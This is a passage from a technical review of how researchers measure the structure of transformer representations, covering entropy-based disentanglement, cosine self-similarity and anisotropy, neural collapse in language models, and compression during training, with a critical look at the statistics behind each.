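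With so few vectors per label, the small-sample bias makes longer labels look more informative than they are. Token B in the example has two vectors in bin 3 and two in bin 4, so its entropy is 1 bit. Suppose we split these four vectors into two pairs at random and give each pair its own label. One time in three, each pair falls in a single bin and the remaining entropy is 0. Otherwise it is 1 bit. The average is 0.67 bits, so the random labels appear to explain a third of a bit.

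The quadgram share is therefore probably too high and the residual too low. Conklin and colleagues include quadgrams only for reference, but they count them in their finding that most of the information is local, so that finding warrants caution too. One way to measure the error would be to shuffle the preceding words among each token's occurrences and recalculate the shares, since anything the shuffled words seemed to explain would be an artefact.

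Conklin and colleagues suggest that the residual holds finer distinctions from the rest of the 512-token window. Conklin's thesis also allows for artefacts that no label would explain. Early in the training of Pythia 410M, the residual reached 75% before the token share began its steady rise. The model had learned very little by then, so a large residual isn't by itself a sign of rich context.

Song and colleagues provide better evidence that distant text matters. They take the average vector of one document, subtract the average for all the other documents, and call the difference $\delta$. If $C$ is the covariance of the vectors within the document, their two measures are

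$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr} C^2}$$

A larger $u$ makes it easier to tell which document a vector came from, and $d_C$ is the effective number of directions in which vectors within the document vary. The trained models settled around $u = 1.08$ and $d_C = 117$. Combining the formulas gives $|\delta|^2/\operatorname{tr} C = u/\sqrt{d_C}$, or about 0.10, so the squared shift between one document and the rest is about a tenth of the average squared distance between a token's vector and its document's average.

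Some of that shift comes from which tokens a document contains, not from context. A document about rivers uses "bank" and "estuary" more often than other documents, which moves its average vector even if each token has the same vector in every document. Comparing the same tokens across documents would remove this effect.

### Cosine similarity between uses of one word

An older approach needs no bins or reference points. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, takes all $n$ occurrences of a word in different sentences and averages the cosine between every pair of their vectors:

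$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(z_j, z_k)$$

A self-similarity of 1 means that context never changes the vector's direction. Lower values suggest that it does, but they have to be compared with the similarity between unrelated words. In GPT-2, the vectors of two random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in the middle layers and close to 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this crowding of vectors into a narrow cone "anisotropy".

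Ethayarajh gives the example of a word with a self-similarity of 0.95. If random words had an average cosine of 0, this would mean context hardly matters. If their average were 0.99, two uses of the same word would be less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-word average for the same layer. Regularity similarly compares the spread of one token's vectors with the spread of all vectors.

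With this correction, self-similarity fell from the lower to the higher layers in GPT-2, BERT and the earlier model ELMo, and it was lowest in the last layer of GPT-2. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among the most context-dependent, although they aren't ambiguous in the way "bank" is. Ethayarajh attributes this to the variety of contexts they appear in. We would also expect it in a causal model like GPT-2, because the model predicts the word after "the" from the vector for "the", so that vector has to contain information about the sentence so far.

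### How the correction can mislead

Subtracting the random-word average doesn't undo the effect of a large component that all the vectors share. Suppose one word has the vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) in two sentences, and another has (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1). Each word has a self-similarity of 0.6, and the average cosine between the two words is 0. Now give all four vectors a third coordinate of 10, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. The self-similarity rises to 0.995 and the average cosine between the words to 0.988, so the corrected score falls from 0.6 to 0.007.

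The corrected score cannot exceed 1 minus the random-word average. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, put that average at 0.885 for the last layer of GPT-2, so even a word whose vector never changed would score only 0.115 there. A low score in such a layer may have little to do with context. Dividing the corrected score by its maximum would help, and in the example above it restores the original 0.6.

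Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to five dimensions dominate cosine similarity in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT and two other transformers. In GPT-2's last layer, a single dimension contributes 76% of the similarity between random words. When they removed the top five dimensions, self-similarity was consistently high in every layer of every model, and the extreme context-dependence of GPT-2's last layer disappeared. Yet setting the dominant dimensions in that layer to zero barely changed GPT-2's predictions.

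They prefer to fix this by standardising the vectors, which means shifting every dimension to a mean of 0 and scaling it to a standard deviation of 1. This brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in GPT-2's last layer, because the dominant dimensions there also vary a lot from token to token.

A correction can also remove too much. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that anisotropy partly reflects syntax and word frequency. They cite work showing that clustered vectors can't always be spread evenly in all directions. If nouns lie closer to other nouns than to verbs, some of the similarity between random words is real structure.

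Even a well-corrected cosine can fail to reflect context that the model uses. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared the two senses of ambiguous words in three models with 117 million to 32 billion parameters. The cosine distance between the senses grew through the early and middle layers, then shrank in the late layers, where the predictions for the two senses differed most. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) used Euclidean distance instead and found that the gap kept growing up to the last layer. If two vectors both get longer, the distance between them can grow while the angle narrows, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. Whatever the explanation, a small angle in a late layer does not show that the model has stopped using the context.

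### Following cosine scores through training

The background similarity also changes during training, which makes it hard to compare self-similarity between checkpoints. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) tracked two measures of how unevenly the vectors of Pythia models are spread, and found that most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Neither measure is the random-word cosine, but a self-similarity curve over that period could easily reflect changes in the overall shape of the space as well as changes in how the model uses context.

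*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) compared representations of different languages across 30 checkpoints of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. Two common similarity scores were already high in the middle layers at the earliest checkpoints, even in a model where a stricter measure of sharing never reached its threshold. The study attributes the high scores to growing anisotropy rather than real sharing between languages.

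In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) avoid much of the problem by comparing cosine distances with human judgements. They used 504 pairs of sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", for which people had rated how related the two uses of the noun are. At each checkpoint, they calculated $R^2$, the share of the variance in these ratings that the cosine distances explain. Adding a constant to every distance or multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change $R^2$, so this method needs no random-word baseline. A dominant dimension whose value varied from sentence to sentence could still distort $R^2$.

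They tested nine Pythia sizes, including a 14-million-parameter model that was not in the original suite. $R^2$ rose sharply at around steps 1,000 and 2,000 (2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens). The exact timing is uncertain because, for all but the smallest model, they used 20 checkpoints, with none between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. The 14-million-parameter model was close to its final $R^2$ of 0.15 by step 2,000, after 1.4% of training. Larger models kept improving, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model reached the highest $R^2$, 0.60, just below the human level of 0.64.

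These results are good evidence that the vectors come to reflect meaning in context, at least when the decisive word comes directly before the noun, as it does in all the sentence pairs. Rivière and Trott also looked for the attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) responsible for this. In the 14-million and 410-million models, they found heads whose attention to the decisive word grew as $R^2$ rose. Disabling these heads made the models worse at separating the senses, especially the smaller one. They also tested sentences in which the decisive word was further from the noun, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", or was a different part of speech. The heads in the 14-million model worked poorly on these sentences, while several in the 410-million model still attended to the right word.

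## How cleanly are concepts separated from one another?

Researchers use "disentangled" in at least three senses, and four tokens are enough to show how they differ. Suppose a model's vectors have only two dimensions and each token always has the same vector:

| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "is" (−1, −1) | "are" (1, −1) |
| Past | "was" (−1, 1) | "were" (1, 1) |

Each token has its own region of the space, which is what Conklin and Smith mean by disentanglement. Each factor also has its own dimension, since the first number depends only on whether the token is singular or plural, and the second only on its tense. Finally, each factor has its own direction, because changing singular to plural always moves the token right and changing present to past always moves it up.

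A representation can have some of these properties without the others. If we rotate all four vectors by 45 degrees, the regions remain separate and the concepts still have directions, but each dimension now depends on both factors. If we instead swap the vectors for "was" and "were", the tokens still have separate regions, but "plural" no longer has a single direction, because it lies to the right in the present tense and to the left in the past.

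### Labels in different regions

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how little two distributions $P$ and $Q$ overlap. It is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P)+H(Q)\big), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they never overlap. Suppose token A falls in bins 1, 1, 2 and 3, and token B in bins 2, 3, 4 and 4:

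| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 1.5 bits |
| Token B | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 1.5 bits |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |

The divergence is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits. If A fell only in bins 1 and 2, and B only in bins 3 and 4, the divergence would be 1 bit.

With two equally common labels, this is the same as the mutual information between vector and label, because the average distribution is then the distribution of all the vectors. With more labels, the two differ. Conklin and Smith compare each label with all the others pooled together, and average the results over the set of labels $S$:

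$$\text{disentanglement} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\text{JSD}\big(P(Z\mid s),\, P(Z\mid \text{not } s)\big)$$

If eight equally common tokens each have their own bin, the mutual information is 3 bits and the disentanglement score is 1. With two tokens or a thousand, the mutual information would change but the score would still be 1.

Pooling avoids comparing every pair of labels, but the score can stay high even when two labels overlap completely. If the eight tokens share four bins, two to a bin, the score falls only to 0.69. If 1,000 tokens share 500 bins in the same way, it is 0.99, although no token can be distinguished from the other one in its bin. Conklin describes the score as a generalisation of homonymy, where two meanings share one form, but a single pair of homonyms in a large vocabulary barely affects it.

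The formula gives equal weight to the label and to everything else pooled together, however rare the label is. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) defines a version with unequal weights. If the weights match the label's frequency, the result is the mutual information between the vector and the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the token is "estuary". For a token that accounts for one in 1,000 tokens, this mutual information is at most 0.011 bits, even with perfect separation. Equal weights put rare and common tokens on the same scale.

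However, the small-sample bias makes rare labels look disentangled. If a token occurs once and the other tokens fill four bins evenly, it scores 0.55 whichever bin it falls in, more than token A scored above. With ten bins, it scores 0.76. At the end of training on a dataset of questions about films, Conklin and Smith measured scores of 0.07 for parts of speech, 0.20 for tokens and 0.24 for bigrams. Bigrams are also the rarest of these labels, so sample size may partly explain that ordering.

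Rotation also changes this score, because Conklin and Smith bin each dimension separately. With three bins per dimension, the four verbs in the first table score 0.46, because each token shares its bin with one other token in every dimension. Rotating them by 45 degrees raises the score to 0.73, because each token then has a bin to itself in one of the dimensions.

### One dimension for each factor

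That same rotation takes another common measure from its maximum to zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, studied variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They wanted each factor behind the images, such as the size or position of a shape, to affect just one of these numbers. Their mutual information gap takes the two dimensions that share the most information with a factor $v_k$, here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$, and averages the difference over $K$ factors:

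$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k) - I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

In the original arrangement of the four verbs, the first dimension has 1 bit of information about singular or plural and the second has none. The reverse is true for tense, so the gap is 1. After the rotation, the four values in each dimension are $-\sqrt{2}$, 0, 0 and $\sqrt{2}$. The two extreme values identify the verb, but a 0 does not determine its number or tense. Each dimension therefore has 0.5 bits about each factor, and the gap is 0.

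Rotating the vectors does not affect how accurate a linear probe can be. The probe multiplies each entry of a vector $z$ by the matching weight in $w$ and adds up the results. Applying the same rotation $R$ to the vectors and the weights gives $(Rw)\cdot(Rz) = w\cdot z$, so the probe makes the same predictions. The rotation also keeps the length of $w$ the same, so the usual penalty on large weights does not change.

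Chen and colleagues wanted a score that falls when a factor is spread over several dimensions. Such a score makes sense if people are going to inspect or adjust the dimensions one by one. It makes less sense for a transformer's residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues showed can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour. It suits the neurons inside a feed-forward network better, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately.

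The gap can be misleading even where the axes matter. If two dimensions both hold a perfect copy of tense and nothing else, the gap for tense is 0. Chen and colleagues intended this too, because they wanted compact representations. The gap can also be too large, which is harder to defend. *FAVAE* (2019) points out that this can happen when one dimension holds every factor. If the four verbs had the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one dimension and the other dimension were constant, the gap would be 1.

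The gap also requires a list of the true factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that in general no method can find these factors from the data alone. Any two or more independent continuous factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new variables that have the same distribution but each depend on all the original factors. The simplest case is two independent normal variables with equal variance, whose joint distribution stays the same after a rotation. Either set of variables can generate the same images, so a representation that separates one set must entangle the other.

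A method can recover the right factors only with labels or built-in assumptions about the model and the data. The theorem doesn't show whether the assumptions built into common methods are good ones, so Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They also found no evidence that more disentangled models needed fewer examples for later tasks. None of these were language models, but the same ambiguity affects any attempt to find a language model's concepts without labels.

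### Distance between groups and spread within them

Other measures drop the axes and compare the distance between two groups' mean vectors with the spread around those means. One version is the class-distance normalised variance. For groups A and B with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and total variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, it is

$$V_{AB} = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}$$

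A low value means tight groups that lie far apart. Rotating the vectors or multiplying them all by the same number has no effect.

Separation also depends on the direction of the spread, which this ratio doesn't measure. Suppose two means are 2 units apart horizontally, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.1 horizontally and 5 vertically. The ratio is 6.25, which suggests poor separation, yet a vertical line divides the groups almost perfectly. If we swap the two standard deviations, the ratio is still 6.25, but the groups overlap almost completely. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) warns of this limitation in its own score, a similar ratio that it tracks from layer to layer.

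Fisher's linear discriminant avoids the problem by finding the direction that maximizes the variance between groups relative to the variance within them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) applies this to vectors for numbers, grouped by their remainder after division. It proves that a linear probe can separate the groups much better in one set of vectors than in another with identical repeating patterns, because the variance within the groups may lie in different directions.

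### Neural collapse in language models

When image classifiers are trained long after they stop making errors on their training data, the vectors for each class converge towards a single point. The class means end up equally far from their centre and at equal angles to one another, and they line up with the corresponding rows of the readout. The readout then picks the class with the nearest mean. Researchers call this neural collapse.

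In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for neural collapse in language models by treating each possible next token as a class, whereas Conklin and Smith's labels refer to the current token. In "The boat drifted to the bank", Wu and Papyan's method assigns the vector for the second "the" to the class "bank".

The theory fits language poorly. Means in $d$ dimensions can only be at equal angles if there are at most $d+1$ classes, and a vocabulary is far larger than that. The same context can also precede different tokens. More than half the sequences in Wu and Papyan's dataset start with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three-quarters of these.

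They trained models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories that contains 29,233 different tokens. There were 30 architectures, with widths from 64 to 1,024 and between one and 12 layers, and training lasted one, three or ten passes through the data. To separate collapse from size, they also compared 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the differences in validation loss between these copies that each measure accounts for:

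| Measure | Trend with size and training | $R^2$ among 21 copies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes | falls | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal distance of means from the centre | improves somewhat | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between means | mixed | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spacing of means over a sphere | improves | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of means with readout rows | no consistent trend | 0.32 | 0.006 |
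| Similar alignment for all classes | improves | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Readout agrees with nearest mean | improves | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

The evidence is strongest for the even spacing of the means and the agreement with the nearest mean. The evidence for a link between spread within classes and loss is weak, because one of seven unrelated measures could easily reach a p-value of 0.049 by chance.

Another problem is that Wu and Papyan's measure of that spread depends on the length of the vectors. They divided $V_{AB}$ by the squared distance between the means again, to put more weight on pairs of classes that lie close together. As a result, doubling the length of every vector cuts the score to a quarter, even though the classes overlap just as much. Wu and Papyan report that the class means moved further from their centre in wider models and with more training, so part of the fall in measured spread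 may only reflect longer vectors.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) describes how a score of this form produced a false result. An earlier version of the study found 145 times less spread in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest, but a factor of 64 came from the largest model's vectors having eight times as many dimensions. With the ordinary ratio, the spread did not fall consistently with size and was higher in the largest model than in the smallest.

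Abrahao also retracts the claim that an average cosine near −1/9 is evidence of collapse. Subtracting the overall mean from ten group means of similar length brings their average cosine to about this value, whatever the model has learned. Wu and Papyan's test of equal angles relies on how much the cosines vary, so it doesn't have this flaw.

### Why some spread has to remain

"The boat drifted to the" and "She opened an account at the" can both precede "bank". If the last vector were the same in both contexts, the model would also give "shore", "branch" and every other token the same probability in one context as in the other. Spread within a class can therefore hold information needed for prediction.

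Abrahao proves a version of this for a category of two tokens. If context affects which of them comes next, their vectors must have a variance of at least

$$D \geq \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I$$

where $\bar q$ is the average probability of the first token within the pair, $R$ is an upper limit on the distance between the tokens' readout rows, and $I$ is the information in nats that context provides about the choice. The limit is loose. Across 286 pairs of tokens, the variance in the difference between the two tokens' scores was typically 21 times the minimum that the same argument allows. The proof shows that the spread can't vanish, but not why there is so much of it.

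Abrahao divided the variance into differences between contexts that precede the same token, differences between tokens in the same category, and differences between categories. The categories were ten k-means clusters of tokens. In 13 of 14 models from three families, context accounted for 79–91% of the variance, token identity for 4–13%, and category for 4–12%.

### Curved and nested arrangements

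Measures based on means detect no separation when two groups share a mean. After the swap of "was" and "were", the singular and plural verbs both average to (0, 0), so the distance between the means is zero even though no singular verb shares a position with a plural one. The same happens if one group forms a ring around the other. Binning the whole space would detect the separation, but binning one dimension at a time would miss it for the swapped verbs.

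One remedy is to compare the groups' shapes as well as their means. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) does this with covariance matrices, which record how strongly the vectors vary in each direction, and shuffles the labels 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. For hate speech, neither the means nor the shapes reliably distinguished the classes. This test would detect a ring around a compact group. It would miss the swapped verbs if we scored number across both tenses and added enough noise to make the two groups' covariances nearly equal.

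The disentanglement score doesn't measure hierarchy. If "robin", "eagle" and "salmon" each have their own region, the score is 1 whether or not the two birds lie closer to each other than to the salmon. Full neural collapse would even remove the hierarchy, since every class would be equally far from every other. To measure hierarchy, researchers have to specify which groups should be close and then compare the vectors with that prediction.

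### Concept separation across checkpoints

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) made this comparison throughout training. In their simplest artificial language, each input combines one of two colours with one of four shapes, and the model has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". As labels, "red circle" is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star". The researchers calculated the similarity between the vectors for every pair of 800 inputs, and correlated the results with two predictions, one that similarity depends on the number of shared attributes and the other that it depends only on whether the labels match.

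The vectors first grouped by shared colour and shape, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. This grouping was clear by epoch 30 but had weakened by epoch 10,000, as the vectors moved towards equal separation by label. Larger models showed both stages more strongly. Two more complex languages also produced early grouping that later weakened, although narrow models kept more of it in a language with nested structure.

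These models repeated a small dataset thousands of times, and every input had exactly one correct answer. Large language models see most of their text only once or a few times, and many contexts have several plausible continuations. Abrahao's checkpoint results suggest that the outcome is different for large language models. In Pythia, the share of variance between categories rose sharply between steps 32 and 64 and peaked at 15–21% by step 512. It then fell to around 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000, and rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes studied. The 1-billion-parameter model did not recover, and the reason is unknown.

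Abrahao then set four criteria in advance and tested OLMo 2 1B:

| Training tokens | Share of variance between categories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| about 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

The results met three criteria, including the early peak and the partial recovery. The fourth required the ratio of spread to distance to rise by a factor of 1.3 from its early minimum, but it rose by a factor of 1.21.

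The categories came from clustering the final checkpoint, which could make later checkpoints look better organised. But categories based on parts of speech gave the same pattern in OLMo 2, with a peak of 12.8%, a minimum of 5.0% and a recovery to 8.4%, so clustering alone doesn't explain the recovery. The share can also fall without the categories moving closer together, if the variance from context grows faster than the variance between categories.

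Separation along a single direction can improve in the same early period. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and subtracted the ungrammatical sentence's final vector from the grammatical one's. They averaged these differences over pairs whose key phrase had appeared in the training text, then tested whether the resulting direction also separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in pairs whose key phrase had not.

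The direction became better at this as the models learned to prefer the grammatical sentence in the unseen pairs. Muckatira and colleagues selected five grammatical phenomena on which the models improved measurably within the 2,000 steps, so the result may not hold for grammar in general. The differences between individual pairs also spread over more dimensions, so the models did not reduce each phenomenon to the average direction, even as that direction became more useful.

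## What do the entropy measures show as a transformer learns?

Conklin and Smith introduced normalised entropy, variation, regularity and disentanglement as a set of measures, and used them to follow small transformers from random weights to the end of training. The models were parsers, which turn a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning.

### A parser with a hard test

Each parser had a two-layer encoder, which computes a vector for every token in the sentence, and a one-layer decoder, which produces the formal expression from those vectors. All the measurements are of the encoder's vectors. Unlike the causal models described earlier, these encoders can use the words on both sides of a token.

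Conklin and Smith trained parsers with vectors of 64, 128 and 256 numbers, using ten random seeds for each size. They used two datasets, SLOG and CFQ. The output in SLOG is an expression in a logical notation called lambda calculus, while the output in CFQ is a database query that answers a question about films.

Both datasets come with a deliberately difficult test set that uses the same grammar as the training data. In CFQ, the test questions contain much the same basic elements as the training questions but combine them as differently as possible (*-CFQ*, 2020). For example, the training questions might ask who directed a film and who married an editor, while a test question asks who married a director. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) found that three standard architectures averaged below 20% on tests of this type, even with about 96,000 training examples. Conklin and Smith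 used the hardest version of this test.

### Words first, then context

On CFQ, the mid-size parser reached its best accuracy on the training data by about step 1,000. Between steps 100 and 1,000, regularity and disentanglement rose for both tokens and parts of speech. Each word's vectors moved into a more distinct region, as did the vectors for nouns and for verbs. Over the same period, regularity and disentanglement fell for bigrams, so a token's vector depended less on which pair of words it belonged to.

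After step 1,000, the changes slowed and reversed direction. Over thousands of steps, bigram regularity rose and token regularity fell as the vectors for each word separated into groups according to the word's neighbours. Total entropy also fell slowly, which is the compression that Conklin and Smith describe.

Accuracy on the hard test set didn't begin to improve until about 10,000 steps after the parser had mastered its training data. Conklin notes in the thesis that bigram regularity and disentanglement increased at around the same time. This makes sense because the test uses familiar words in new combinations, but the timing doesn't show that one change caused the other.

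### What the final values add up to

These are the averages for the mid-size parser at the end of training:

| Dataset and label | Total entropy | Variation | Regularity | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, part of speech | 0.953 | 0.936 | 0.017 | 0.071 |
| CFQ, token | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.053 | 0.196 |
| CFQ, bigram | 0.953 | 0.837 | 0.063 | 0.241 |
| SLOG, part of speech | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.036 | 0.148 |
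| SLOG, token | 0.957 | 0.850 | 0.107 | 0.353 |
| SLOG, bigram | 0.957 | 0.754 | 0.097 | 0.373 |

Under the paper's formula, regularity equals total entropy minus variation. This holds for CFQ tokens (0.953 − 0.900 = 0.053). For CFQ bigrams, the formula gives 0.953 − 0.837 = 0.116, but the value in the table is 0.063, which matches token variation minus bigram variation (0.900 − 0.837). The SLOG values follow the same pattern, apart from rounding. So the bigram regularity in the table appears to count only what the bigram adds once we know the token, a step the formula doesn't include.

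On this reading, the total entropy for CFQ has three parts: 0.053 for the token, 0.063 for the rest of the bigram, and 0.837 that neither label explains. If the training curves use the same calculation, bigram regularity could rise either because a word's vectors spread out and the neighbouring word accounts for the extra spread, or because the vectors for each bigram draw closer together.

Compression can also lower token regularity by itself. If total entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.95 while token variation stays at 0.90, token regularity falls from 0.07 to 0.05, even though the vectors for each word are as spread out as before. The fall in token regularity is therefore weaker evidence of growing dependence on context than the rise in bigram regularity.

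About 88% of the entropy in CFQ remains unexplained, but the parser may still hold a lot of information about words, because the measure averages over single dimensions. With ten bins, for example, a token regularity of 0.053 is only 0.18 bits per dimension, but 128 independent dimensions would together provide more than 20 bits, enough to distinguish a million tokens. Real dimensions share some information, so the true total is lower, but a score calculated one dimension at a time doesn't measure how much lower.

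The compression is modest. Normalised entropy can't exceed 1 and ends at 0.953 in this model, so it can't have fallen by more than about 0.05. A few growing outliers could also cause a fall of this size by stretching the bins, even if most of the vectors didn't move closer together.

### Does the loss favour structure?

To find out whether this organisation goes with lower loss, Conklin and Smith compared the 100 runs mentioned earlier, all of the mid-size parser on SLOG, at each step. From step 100 to 200, runs with a lower loss had higher values on all four token measures, including total entropy. Higher total entropy means that their vectors had spread out more, which is the opposite of compression.

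From then until step 600, lower loss correlated with higher regularity and disentanglement, and for most of that time with lower variation. The correlation between loss and disentanglement was strongest at −0.58 for tokens and −0.71 for parts of speech. Conklin and Smith conclude that the training objective selects for structure, and more strongly for separating parts of speech than for separating individual tokens.

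A simpler explanation for at least some of this is that runs learn at slightly different speeds. At step 300, a run that is ahead of the others will have both a lower loss and more organised vectors. Anything that changes steadily during this period would correlate with loss, whether or not it helps the model. Comparing runs at the same loss, instead of at the same step, would remove the effect of these differences in speed.

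### How much can ten runs show?

Conklin and Smith also checked whether the measures predict which parsers do best on the hard test. Across the ten final mid-size CFQ models, accuracy correlated with bigram disentanglement (r = 0.65, p = 0.04) and bigram regularity (r = 0.61, p = 0.06). They suggest that tighter and better separated groups for each context help the decoder handle familiar words in new contexts.

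With only ten runs, these correlations are very uncertain. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is 0.03 to 0.91 for disentanglement and −0.03 to 0.90 for regularity. Conklin and Smith also say they report the values with the clearest effect on performance. Three measures with three sets of labels, plus total entropy, make ten possible correlations. If these were independent and none were real, at least one would reach p = 0.04 about a third of the time. A single p-value just below 0.05 is therefore weak evidence here, though the one-third figure is only a rough guide because the correlations are not independent.

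There was also little variation in accuracy between runs to explain. Average accuracy was 7.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.4 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 0.6 points. Even the best of these parsers got most of the test questions wrong, so the correlations are based on small differences between poor parsers. They don't show what the vectors of a parser that had solved the task would look like. Average accuracy on SLOG was higher, at 27.8%, and repeating the analysis on its 100 runs would be a much better test.

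### Why wider parsers compress more

Wider parsers did better on both tasks and ended with lower entropy per dimension. Their token and part-of-speech representations overlapped more, but their bigram representations overlapped less. The compression seems surprising at first, since a wider model has less need to compress its representations.

Conklin and Smith explain this with an analogy to Morse code. Each Morse symbol is either a dot or a dash, while a written letter is one of 26, so a Morse message needs more symbols but each is easier to recognise on a bad line. In the analogy, the number of dimensions corresponds to the length of the message, and the range of values a dimension uses corresponds to the number of possible symbols.

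Suppose a model has to distinguish 4,096 meanings. It could use three dimensions with 16 levels each, or twelve dimensions with two levels each. If every dimension runs from −1 to 1, the 16 levels are 0.13 apart, so an error of 0.07 can turn one level into the next. Two levels are 2 apart, so confusing them takes an error of 1. A wide model has enough dimensions for the second arrangement, which has less entropy per dimension and tolerates more noise.

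Low entropy doesn't guarantee well-spaced levels. With ten bins, a dimension has an entropy of 1 bit whether its values are split evenly between bins 1 and 10 or between bins 5 and 6. The first case is far more robust, because in the second a tiny error could move a value from one bin to the other. Wider models may also compress more per dimension simply because they can divide the same information among more dimensions, whether or not this protects them from noise.

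### Is the compression a response to noise?

Conklin and Smith use noise to explain both the effect of width and the whole period after step 1,000. Each training step uses a small random sample of the data, so the updates are partly random. Once a model fits its training data, the useful part of the update becomes very small, but the random part keeps disturbing the weights. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the study of small networks whose binned estimates fell during training, describes this as a change from drift to random diffusion and links the compression to it. Conklin and Smith argue that the parser's vectors must become robust to these disturbances, or the loss would start to rise again.

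They inferred this because the measures stopped correlating with loss at roughly the time compression began. They did not add noise to a trained parser to see whether later checkpoints coped with it better, or vary the amount of noise during training.

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) varied the randomness of the updates, using the type of small network from the 2017 study. They trained some networks on the entire dataset at every step, which removes that randomness. Networks with the tanh activation function, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, compressed about as much as they did with random samples. Networks with the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, did not compress with either method, even though their updates also went from mostly drift to mostly noise.

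As the weights of a tanh network grow, more of its values get close to −1 or 1 and fall into the same few bins, so noise isn't needed to explain the compression. This explanation probably doesn't apply to the parsers, because a transformer's vectors don't normally pass through tanh. But it shows that compression late in training can have other causes, so the timing alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

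Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and generalisation can occur separately. Tanh networks trained on less data compressed while overfitting, which means they did worse on new examples than on training examples. Some linear networks, which have no activation function, generalised well without compressing. So even if noise does make the parsers compress, it wouldn't follow that compression improved their test accuracy.

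More recent work has tested how noise affects language models at different points in training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models that had trained for longer. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, added noise to checkpoints from five language models and measured how much the models' predictions changed. These models also became more sensitive to noise during training. In the two whose learning rate stayed constant for a long time before falling, sensitivity was flat at first, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell.

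This is evidence against the idea that long training makes models more robust to noise in general. A narrower version of Conklin and Smith's argument could still be true. Updates shrink as the learning rate falls, so a model can remain stable under its own updates while becoming more sensitive to noise of a fixed size. Both studies also measured how changing the weights affected predictions, whereas Conklin and Smith's claim is about how the vectors are arranged.

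Two experiments on the parsers would settle much of this. The first would add the same amount of noise to checkpoints from step 1,000 and step 20,000 and compare how much the loss rises. The second would train a parser on the full dataset at every step. If its entropy still fell as much as before, random updates could not be the main cause.

### The same measures in BERT and Pythia

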